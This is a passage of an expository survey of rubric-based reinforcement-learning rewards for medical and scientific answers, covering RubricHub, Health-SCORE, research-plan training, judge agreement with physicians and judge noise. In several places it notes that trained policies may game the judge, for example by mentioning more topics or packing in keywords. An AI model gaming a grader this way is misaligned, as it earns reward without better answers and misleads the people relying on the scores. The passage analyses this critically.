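The comparison with direct ratings removes part of this problem. GPT-4o-mini supplied those ratings too, so a general bias, such as one towards long answers, would have helped both policies. But only one policy was trained with criterion-based rewards, and HealthBench also grades by criteria. If GPT-4o-mini tends to mark a criterion as met when an answer mentions its topic, rubric training teaches the policy to mention more topics, which also raises its HealthBench score. Regrading the saved answers with GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual judge, or with physicians would show how much of the gain remains.

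GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because its answers are letters. Training with direct ratings gave a score of 34.1% there in the first version, so a 7% relative gain is about 2.4 percentage points. The standard deviation across four repetitions of the test was between 1.0 and 5.0 points, depending on the reward. This gain may therefore be chance, and the larger gain depends on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

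### Better rubrics for the same questions

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions from the RaR datasets and replaced the rubrics. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 47.7% on HealthBench when trained with the original rubrics and 62.1% when trained with the new ones. On ResearchQA, the test built from survey articles, its score rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

The new rubrics are written in three steps. A model first writes criteria using a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. A model then merges the rubrics from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, into one. Finally, a model compares two excellent answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional, so that strong policies can still gain points. The full RubricHub collection has about 110,000 questions with rubrics, and medicine and science each make up 27.1% of it.

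Most of the benefit doesn't need the full procedure. When Li and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.1 for rubrics, training reached 60.9% on HealthBench, and the three steps together raised this to 66.2%. The rise from 47.7% may be due more to longer rubrics and the newer models that write them. A medical question in RubricHub has more than 30 criteria on average, four times as many as in RaR-Medicine, and a policy trained on long lists learns to cover many points, which raises its HealthBench score.

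Li and colleagues also found that adding negative criteria, or pitfalls, to the training reward lowered the score to 63.2%, from 66.2% with positive criteria alone. They attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy in grading negative criteria, and so left them out. This is a reasonable way to raise the score, but it means that the reward has no direct penalty for bad advice. For example, a model that tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance loses nothing by also telling him to drive himself to hospital.

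With an extra imitation stage before reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3%. Li and colleagues point out that this is higher than GPT-5's 67.2%. It is also higher than the raw score of 56.9 that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, though differences in the judge may account for some of that gap. It seems much more likely that training on tens of thousands of rubrics made this small model unusually good at rubric tests than that it gives better medical advice than GPT-6 Astra.

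### Reusable criteria

A team can write a few general criteria and choose among them for each question, instead of writing a new rubric every time. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) started from the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes. They grouped the criteria into clusters using text embeddings, which place sentences with similar meanings close together. Then they cleaned up the clusters by hand and wrote one general criterion for each, 29 in total. For example, "doesn't invent a patient detail" and "doesn't invent a laboratory result" both become a criterion against making up clinical information. Two experts spent weeks checking 500 of the cluster assignments.

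For each conversation, a language model rates the relevance of all 29 criteria from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score above a threshold, which leaves 11.5 criteria on average. Each positive criterion that is met adds 1 to the reward, and each negative criterion that is met subtracts 1. The training code then normalises the sum. All criteria count equally, so missing a life-threatening diagnosis affects the reward as much as poor formatting does.

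The selection step was crucial. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, the method scored 34.5% on health data tasks with selection and 5.1% with all 29 criteria. The full list does worse because it includes criteria such as "The answer should provide a combination therapy", which is right for some patients and wrong for many others.

General criteria also leave out specific facts. For example, Yang and colleagues require an answer to follow "the latest clinical guidelines" but do not state what those are. Aich and colleagues call this flaw ungrounded verification.

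Even so, the results are good. Yang and colleagues tested the trained policies with the physicians' original rubrics instead of Health-SCORE's own criteria. On health data tasks, Health-SCORE did about as well as training on the physicians' rubrics. It scored 34.5%, against 32.1% for rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt and 27.8% for a single generic criterion. The lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics is small for a theme with only 477 conversations, and Health-SCORE has an advantage on this test because its 29 criteria condense rubrics from the same theme. Health-SCORE also came first on CSEDB, a Chinese test of clinical safety and effectiveness with its own rubrics, which is better evidence that the training works.

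Longer answers don't explain the gains, since answers averaged 364 tokens (words or parts of words) after training with Health-SCORE, down from 683 for the original model. In one example, a user asks for details about a child with an ear infection to be rewritten as a clinical note. The original model added a bulging eardrum that nobody had reported, and its note scored −0.25. The trained model kept to the reported facts, and its note scored 0.82.

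Yang and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with a second judge, OpenAI's o3. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.6% when GPT-4.1 judged the answers and from 65.0% to 68.8% when o3 did, and the two judges agreed similarly on the other four HealthBench axes. But the answers in this check came from GPT-5, which was given the criteria in its prompt and not trained on them. The check therefore supports using the criteria as instructions, but it doesn't rule out that the trained Qwen policies learned to write answers that a particular judge scores highly. Both judges are also OpenAI models, so they may share some errors.

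### Training on research papers

Research plans usually have no reference answer, and running the proposed experiments takes too long to serve as a reward. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) instead builds rubrics from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, reads a paper and writes the research goal as it stood before the work began, along with 15 features that a good plan must have. Claude Sonnet 4 keeps the best ten. The model being trained sees only the goal and proposes a plan of at most 750 words.

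The judge is a fixed copy of the policy from before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The policy can learn from this earlier version of itself because the judge has a rubric and a reference solution, both taken from the paper, and checking whether a plan controls for a particular confounder is easier than thinking of the confounder.

Goel and colleagues found that small judge models are too lenient when they only decide whether a plan covers a criterion. For each criterion, their judge therefore checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort, and lists any violations. The criterion counts as met only if there are none. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan is too long or in the wrong format.

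The criteria from the papers and the general guidelines both contribute to the gains from training. In tests on a smaller model, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the full method raised the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 29.7%. Without the criteria from the papers, the trained model met 20.9%, and without the general guidelines it met 19.8%. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions lowered the share to 3.4%, because it picked up their style and began to ignore explicit requirements.

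This project has the most convincing evaluation of the five, because people compared the results. Twenty-five machine-learning experts assessed plans for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per assessment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time, with a margin of 5.3 points. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the other plan twice. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is fairly modest given how clearly the experts preferred the trained model's plans. The experts considered 84% of the extracted criteria necessary for a good plan.

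| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The last two rows show the drawbacks of the training. The plans became more thorough but also more complicated. During training, the judge's scores for efficient use of money and effort kept rising while Claude's fell, so the reward was pushing the policy in the wrong direction on the criterion where the experts later liked its plans least. Claude's overall scores also stopped rising as fast as the judge's after about 120 steps, and the team used the model from step 100.

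The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a comparison with Grok 4, a much larger model from xAI. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so these preferences are opinions about how the research would go.

There was no human study of the plans for medicine and other sciences. Three leading models graded those plans with the rubrics, and the plans' scores rose by a relative 12–22%. On the machine-learning plans, the majority verdict of these three models agreed only weakly with the experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A policy trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, and it scored higher on goals from recent preprints than the policy trained on preprints. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models learn what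 makes a research plan good in general. The models may also have learned what language models score highly, and no expert has checked the plans outside machine learning.

### A judge that can look up the answer

Bhattarai and colleagues give the judge even more help. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, writes questions about roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection and gives each question 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives only the question. The judge, the smaller gpt-oss-20b, also receives the rubric and the source passage, so it can check claims against the text instead of relying on what it learned in training. It can award part of a criterion's points. If the judge's output is unreadable, the answer gets a reward of zero.

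On questions held back from training, the untrained model earned 26.1% of the points. Training it to imitate answers based on the same documents raised this to 41.8%, and reinforcement learning with the rubrics raised it to 71.7%. That is close to the score of gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the rubrics and is about 15 times larger.

The eight-billion-parameter model can't have learned the contents of documents it never saw, but it may have learned to be more precise and to state its assumptions, as Bhattarai and colleagues hope. However, each criterion also comes with a list of expected keywords, so the model could have earned points by packing its answers with likely technical terms. We can't tell from the 71.7% result which explanation is right, because the same judge graded both the training and the test, and the team had no human ratings to compare it with.

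Tests with fixed answers are more informative here:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |

These scores don't depend on a language-model judge, and none of the questions come from the training documents. Keywords don't help with multiple-choice questions either, so the policy probably learned something useful about answering scientific questions, though it is less clear how much. The untrained model did no better than guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, and some of the gain may come from working through the options or giving an answer in the required form. The gains in mathematics are small, and all four results come from a single training run.

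## Do judges reach the same verdicts as doctors and scientists?

Many of these training results depend on a judge's verdicts, so it matters whether an expert would reach the same ones. One test is to have physicians and a judge grade the same answers and count how often they agree. But physicians often disagree with one another, so a judge that disagrees with a physician isn't necessarily wrong.

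### How often physicians disagree

For HealthBench, at least two physicians checked each of thousands of model answers against the test's consensus criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed this often about whether answers met the criteria even though OpenAI had chosen these 34 criteria because physicians agreed that they matter.

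Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the verdicts into three parts:

| Source | Share of variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Which criterion it is | 15.8% |
| Which physician is grading | 2.4% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first row shows that answers meet some criteria more often than others. The second row shows that few physicians are generally strict or lenient. Removing the verdicts of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

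The 81.8% in the last row includes ordinary differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement over individual cases, because the statistical model has no term for the answer. The paper's other figures allow a rough split. Two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, and the variance between verdicts on the same case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60% of the variation comes from physicians disagreeing about the same answer, and the other 40% from differences between answers and between criteria.

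Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases physicians disagree on, mostly without success. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting a few bad criteria wouldn't solve the problem. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and a classifier that used text embeddings did no better than chance.

Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unsettled, but fill in missing details differently. This difference still explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

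No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would change their own verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### The highest score a judge can get

Suppose two physicians grade 100 cases. They both say "met" on 66, both say "unmet" on 12, and split on the other 22. These rates are close to those in HealthBench. On a split case, any verdict agrees with one physician and contradicts the other. Even a judge that matches the physicians on all 78 cases where they agree would therefore match only 89% of their individual verdicts.

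The limit on macro-F1 depends on what the judge does with the split cases:

| Grader | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Judge that always answers "met" | 0.44 |
| One physician, compared with the other | 0.69 |
| Judge that is right whenever the physicians agree and answers "met" on every split | 0.81 |
| Judge that is right whenever the physicians agree and answers "unmet" on every split | 0.87 |

A judge can therefore agree with physicians as well as they agree with each other and still be well below the best possible score.

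### GPT-4.1 and newer judges

Measured by macro-F1, GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, both agree with physicians slightly better than a typical physician does. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against individual physicians in OpenAI's original check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026), which introduces a set of open medical models, reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians compared with others who graded the same case. The physicians' score is close to the 0.69 in the example. DAIR.AI's summary of HealthBench places GPT-4.1 between the 51st and the 88th percentile of physicians, depending on the theme.

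Borgohain and Mariathas think GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 reflects the physicians' disagreement more than any weakness of the model, which seems only partly right. A judge that contradicted physicians only on split cases would score at least 0.81, so GPT-4.1 must also misjudge some cases on which the physicians agree.

The same judge scores higher where experts agree more. In *PRBench*, the test of legal and financial questions, two experts reached a macro-F1 of 0.813 with each other, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.802 with them. A judge's macro-F1 means little without knowing how well experts agree on the same test, so the higher score doesn't show that GPT-4.1 knows more about law than about medicine.

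The HealthBench check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria, not the ones physicians wrote for a single conversation. Results on one kind of criterion may not hold for the other. When Gemma-4-31B and GPT-4.1 both graded gpt-oss-120b's answers, Gemma gave a score 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on HealthBench Consensus but 6.9 points higher on the full test.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on criteria specific to each conversation. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine, with 1,022 criteria. Two physicians graded an answer to nearly every conversation, and a group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. The two physicians had agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 0.756. Against the settled verdicts, nine judge set-ups had macro-F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851.

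All nine judges seem to beat the physicians, but the comparison is unfair because the judges were compared with the settled verdicts and the physicians with each other. When two physicians disagree, the settled verdict matches one of their verdicts. If the group left the agreed verdicts unchanged, the two physicians matched the settled verdicts 87.8% of the time on average, which is better than the best judge. That figure is too generous to the physicians, because their own verdicts helped determine the settled ones.

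*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a better design because nobody is graded against a standard that includes their own verdict. Three senior physicians grade every criterion, and each is compared only with the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence on more recent judges. They compared several judges with experts on 100 medical and 100 science questions, with about 3,200 verdicts in each field. These are the macro-F1 scores:

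| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.806 | 0.807 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.797 | 0.794 |
| The three above combined | 0.805 | 0.803 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.763 | 0.745 |

The first three judges are the frontier models that Mahmoud and colleagues use as a reference panel to check cheaper training judges. The open model gpt-oss-120b did about as well. In the combined row, a criterion counts as unmet only if all three frontier models reject it. This rule did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 alone, which suggests that the three often disagree with the experts on the same verdicts.

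Mahmoud and colleagues say these scores fall within the range of human agreement, but they take that range from HealthBench and PRBench. They don't report how well two experts agreed on these 200 questions, and the worked example shows how much that matters. A score of 0.80 would be close to the best possible if the experts agreed as rarely as HealthBench's physicians, but it would mean the judge made many real errors if they agreed on nearly everything.

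The answers also came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these rubrics. A policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge will write different answers, and the judge may agree with experts less often on those. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

### Clinicians in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, got much worse results. They used 524 questions from Rwandan community health workers, written as requests for help with a patient. Five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six doctors from a district hospital rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and likelihood of harm. Two doctors rated each answer separately, then discussed any scores that were more than one point apart.

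Five judges rated the same answers on the same criteria. A judge counted as matching the doctors on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 |
| MedGemma | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| gpt-oss | 0 |

GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight. Williams and colleagues tried to cancel out these tendencies by averaging the judges' scores, with weights chosen to fit the doctors'. The best combination matched the doctors on five criteria.

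Every judge failed on potential for demographic bias, which covers bias by age, gender, ethnicity or income. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the doctors saw possible bias in some of them. The study can't show which of the doctors' concerns were justified, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can agree with doctors and still be wrong. But a judge that gives every answer a perfect score can't identify the biased ones.

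The count of matched criteria compares averages, so a judge could have the right average while giving its high scores to the wrong answers. A judge could also rank every answer correctly and fail because it is always half a point too strict, which would do no harm in GRPO. Kendall's tau avoids this problem by comparing only how two raters rank the answers (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). It averaged 0.51 between two judges, 0.37 between two doctors and 0.24 between a judge and a doctor. The doctors agreed more with each other than with the judges probably in part because their discussions brought their scores closer together.

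The judges were very consistent when they rated the same answers again, and they were cheap. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a doctor. Most judges' scores were further from the doctors' scores when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English. The gap grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma and 0.05 for Claude.

The type of criterion probably explains much of the contrast with HealthBench. HealthBench's judge gives a yes or no on something specific, while the judge in Rwanda had to decide whether an answer deserved a 3 or a 4 for taking account of "regional, cultural, and resource-specific factors". The prompt also included no Rwandan guidelines. Williams and colleagues think that adding guidelines and more worked examples might narrow the gap. Their judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

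They conclude that it's too early to stop using human experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, likewise recommends using judges to extend clinicians' review, for example to routine monitoring, but not to replace it.

Conversation-specific criteria can also fail to fit the local context. Hisada and colleagues translated a Brazilian conversation about chest pain and its rubric into Japanese. One criterion, worth 9 points, still required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers from 18 models met it. After physicians changed the number to 119, Japan's emergency number, 48 of the same answers met the criterion. The judge's verdicts may have been correct both times, but only the second set helps show whether the advice was good for a patient in Japan.

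### Fewer checks in science

Human checks of judges are fewer and smaller in science than in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 healthcare studies, and HealthBench has about 61,000 physician verdicts. The scientific checks were mostly done while developing new tests and involve a few thousand verdicts at most.

Apart from the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, the most detailed is in ProfBench, where Wang and colleagues report the macro-F1 of more than 40 judge set-ups against the experts' verdicts, including these three:

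| Judge | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 0.902 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.809 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.762 | 0.693 |

Better models are better judges in physics, but in chemistry a small model from 2024 does as well as GPT-5. The cause is probably something that affects all judges equally, because GPT-5 should still have an advantage even if the chemistry criteria are harder to apply. The judges don't see the original question, which may matter more in chemistry. Chemistry may also have few unmet criteria, so a handful of errors would lower every judge's score.

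Another possibility is that the chemists' verdicts are unreliable. Wang and colleagues had two more experts regrade 1,127 of the verdicts and found almost perfect agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 (like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters). But this figure combines physics and chemistry with finance and consulting, so it doesn't show how well the chemists agreed with each other.

Two smaller checks give different results. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on 135 submissions. On whether a proposed law was valid, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.82, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models clear up vague or contradictory requests in computational science, compared two judges with human raters on 80 cases. Kappa was 0.64 for Gemini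 2.5 Pro and 0.70 for GPT-5.2 on one of its two main measures, but only 0.47 for both on the other.

Judges also grade long research reports, some of them on scientific subjects. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), three judges reached macro-F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 against human graders, at least 12 points below the best agreement between humans. The judges in *DRBench Pro* (2026) scored higher, at 0.84 to 0.89 on 3,695 verdicts. Its criteria come from facts and links in Wikipedia, and checking whether a report contains a particular fact is easier than checking whether it is well argued.

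Adding a third verdict, "partially met", lowered agreement in both tests. Agreement fell by about 20 points in ResearchRubrics, while in DRBench Pro the drop ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some drop is inevitable, because three options give people and judges more ways to disagree, but the size of the drop is a reason for caution about rewards that include partial credit for a criterion, which Bhattarai and colleagues' judge can give.

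### Agreement on which answer is better

A judge could match experts on every criterion and still rank answers differently, because rankings also depend on the criteria's weights, the formula that combines them and anything the rubric leaves out.

In DRBench Pro, how closely scores agreed with experts depended heavily on the formula used to combine verdicts on individual criteria. Three experts rated 72 reports for overall quality. The share of criteria met had a rank correlation of 0.597 with their ratings. A formula that gives credit for covering the main branches of a topic and for following chains of related facts had a correlation of 0.833, using the same verdicts.

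In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, experts and judges both chose between pairs of plans. The judges agreed with the experts' majority 78–84% of the time on which plan better met the requirements. They agreed only 50–66% of the time on which plan was clearer to carry out, and guessing would give 50%. The kappa of 0.30 for overall preference, mentioned earlier, corresponds to 69.2% agreement.

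The judges in that study were also stricter than the experts on individual criteria. When the experts considered a criterion unmet, the judges agreed in 89–98% of cases, but they also rejected criteria that the experts accepted. Goel and colleagues think the experts gave more credit when an answer partly met a criterion. So judges aren't always too lenient, although cheap ones often are.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) gives the clearest contrast between agreement on whether a paper followed instructions and agreement on its scientific merit. Scientists wrote rubrics for open problems in their own fields before they saw any of the AI-written papers that tried to solve them. The rubric-based verdict matched the scientist's own in all 41 cases on whether a paper had followed the requested direction, but only 69% of the time on scientific quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper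 didn't tell a story, a reasonable objection that few people would think to write into a rubric. The team therefore uses its rubrics only to check necessary conditions and leaves scientific merit to experts.

Experts often disagree about merit. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas on six qualities, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.43 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6 Astra therefore predicts one expert's opinion about as well as another expert does, though neither predicts it very well.

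Judges also seem to be worse at finding errors that no criterion mentions. For MeditronFO, a clinician reviewed 60 synthetic training items and found six with factual errors and four with unsafe recommendations. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B checked the same items for general types of error, and each found three of the six and two of the four. These numbers are small and depend on one clinician's opinion, but a judge that misses half of the unsafe recommendations can't make up for a rubric that omits them.

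## How much does a verdict change when the same answer is judged again?

The judges in the Rwandan study often disagreed with doctors, but they gave nearly the same ratings when they judged the same answers again. Researchers measure this consistency by sending one answer and one criterion to the same judge several times, with identical instructions, and counting how often the verdict changes.

Verdicts change because a language model picks each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely word (greedy decoding), so the verdict should never change. It sometimes does, because small rounding differences in the provider's computers can change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed 2–9% of their verdicts in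 tests that either repeated the question at temperature zero or added a random string to it. Some providers don't let users set the temperature. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), every judge ran at temperature zero except GPT-5.6 Luna, which only runs at 1.0.

### How often verdicts change

One of the highest consistency figures comes from mathematics. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b judge ten fixed solutions ten times each, and its verdicts agreed with each other 98.3% of the time. On a larger sample of 664 verdicts, the same judge agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time. Random flips are too rare to explain most of its disagreement with the annotators, so the judge must repeat many of its errors.

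Even when verdicts are very consistent, a candidate's overall result can change from one run to the next. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a geometry exam that a model graded four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria for each of 435 candidates. Any two runs agreed on 98.4% of verdicts on average, but 23 candidates (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others. One changed verdict is enough to change the result for a candidate close to the pass mark. The test of open scientific problems in *Into the Unknown* has a similar weakness, because a paper passes only if it meets every relevant criterion.

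Other tests found much more noise. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) covers judges that compare two answers. There, the outcome changed on 2.0% to 21.2% of prompts, depending on how the judge was set up.

Verdicts can also change much more on some questions than on others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models to choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the most common choice for that question. But one model made the same choice all 50 times on 8 of the questions, and the other did so on 10, while on the worst question 56% of choices differed from the most common one. This was a stress test, since both answers were good. The answers also swapped places between runs, so some of the changes reflect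 a preference for whichever answer came first.

The judge matters too. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team led by Tencent, had three models grade the same 100 answers to PRBench's legal and financial questions four times for *RAR²*:

| Judge | Average standard deviation of an answer's score | Answers with the same score all four times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.45 points | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.06 points | 62% |
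| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.42 points | 40% |

### Real differences and noise

Flipped verdicts distort the comparison between rollouts more on some criteria than on others. Yin and colleagues use a pass probability, q, the chance that the judge marks a given answer as meeting a given criterion. If q is 1 or 0, the verdict never changes. If q is 0.9, two verdicts on the same answer differ 18% of the time, and if q is 0.5 they differ half the time.

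The variance of the verdicts on a criterion then has two parts:

variance of a verdict = variance of q between answers + average of q(1 − q) within answers

The first part comes from differences between answers that the judge detects again and again. The second is judge noise. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to the man with chest pain, and the rubric has one clear criterion and one vague one:

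| Criterion | q | Variance of q | Average of q(1 − q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 1 for eight answers, 0 for the other eight | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Explains the danger well | 0.5 for all 16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With one verdict per answer, both criteria get about eight "met" and eight "unmet", and nothing in the verdicts shows that those for the vague criterion are random. GRPO uses both sets of verdicts in the same way, so it also makes answers more likely when they were marked "met" by chance. When the judge grades each answer five times, it marks the ambulance criterion "met" either all five times or not at all, but it usually marks the vague one "met" two or three times.

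### Averaging several verdicts

Phi (φ) is the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between answers. It's also the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. In the table, φ is 1 for the ambulance criterion and 0 for the vague one.

Averaging K verdicts on each answer keeps the stable differences and divides the noise by K. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that is stable, is therefore:

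reliability = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more measurements. For φ = 0.3 and five verdicts, it gives 1.5/2.2 = 0.68:

| Verdicts per answer (K) | Reliability when φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

The first few extra verdicts help most. Going from five to ten doubles the cost and adds only 0.13.

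Averaging doesn't correct bias, though. If a judge is right about a particular answer 70% of the time, the majority of five verdicts is right 84% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time.

This probably explains why taking a majority vote among one judge's repeated verdicts has helped so little in some tests. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research reports, compared 11 judge set-ups with experts on 402 criteria. Taking the majority of three verdicts improved accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. However, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that voting made judges of research reports and coding work more accurate, though each extra vote added less. Combining different judges can help more if they make different mistakes.

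### Dropping the noisy criteria

Yin and colleagues use repeated verdicts to decide which criteria should count towards the reward. For each question, the policy writes 16 rollouts, and the judge (gpt-oss-120b) judges each rollout five times on each criterion. A criterion should count only if the stable differences between rollouts are at least as large as the noise that remains after averaging the five verdicts. This means its reliability must be at least one half, which with five verdicts is equivalent to a φ of at least 1/6.

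Sixteen rollouts are too few to measure φ precisely, so the method estimates the probability that the criterion is reliable enough. It starts from the assumption that φ is probably low and updates this using the number of "met" verdicts for each rollout. A gate keeps the criterion if the probability is at least 0.55 and otherwise drops it for all 16 rollouts. The starting assumption alone gives a probability of about 0.48, so a criterion generally needs some evidence that it is reliable to stay.

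There are exceptions, which the paper calls fail-open safeguards. The gate keeps a criterion if:

- it carries at least 8 points, positive or negative
- the verdicts contain too little evidence to assess it

It also keeps the whole rubric if fewer than three rollouts have a complete set of verdicts, or if it would otherwise drop every criterion with positive points.

In the chest-pain rubric, calling an ambulance (+10) and driving to hospital (−8) would always count, while the list of medicines (+4) could be dropped. Protecting the critical criteria is reasonable because a policy that gets no reward for them may stop meeting them. But noise in a 10-point criterion distorts the reward more than noise in a 4-point one, so protecting these criteria also keeps some of the most harmful noise. Rewriting a critical criterion until the judge applies it consistently would be better than keeping it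 unchanged or dropping it.

### What the gate gained

The team trained two policies on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 1,000, using the full rubrics:

| Policy | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.23 | 49.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.74 | 74.34 |

The policies in the "without" column also learned from the average of five verdicts per criterion, so the gains of 3.5 and 4.6 points come from the gate, not the averaging. The gate also beat two other recent methods of adjusting rubric rewards, ARL and POW3R.

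Two control experiments with the smaller policy support this explanation. Dropping the same share of criteria at random lowered its score to 43.09, so a shorter rubric doesn't help by itself. A simpler gate that estimates reliability directly and ignores the uncertainty in the estimate reached 48.65. Most of the benefit comes from measuring reliability at all, and the more elaborate statistics add about one point.

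However, the result is sensitive to the threshold. At 0.40, the gate dropped only 1.6% of HealthBench criteria, and the small policy scored 46.71, hardly more than without a gate. At 0.70, it dropped 25.8%, and the score fell to 44.62, worse than without a gate. These scores are from the test conversations, so if they influenced the choice of 0.55, the reported gain is somewhat too high. Another team would probably have to find its own threshold.

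Gains levelled off at five verdicts. Going from five to seven took 40% more judging but changed scores by at most 0.54%, and scores were slightly worse in three of the four comparisons. The formula predicts that the two extra verdicts raise reliability from 0.68 to 0.75 if φ is 0.3, but this evidently didn't help the policy.

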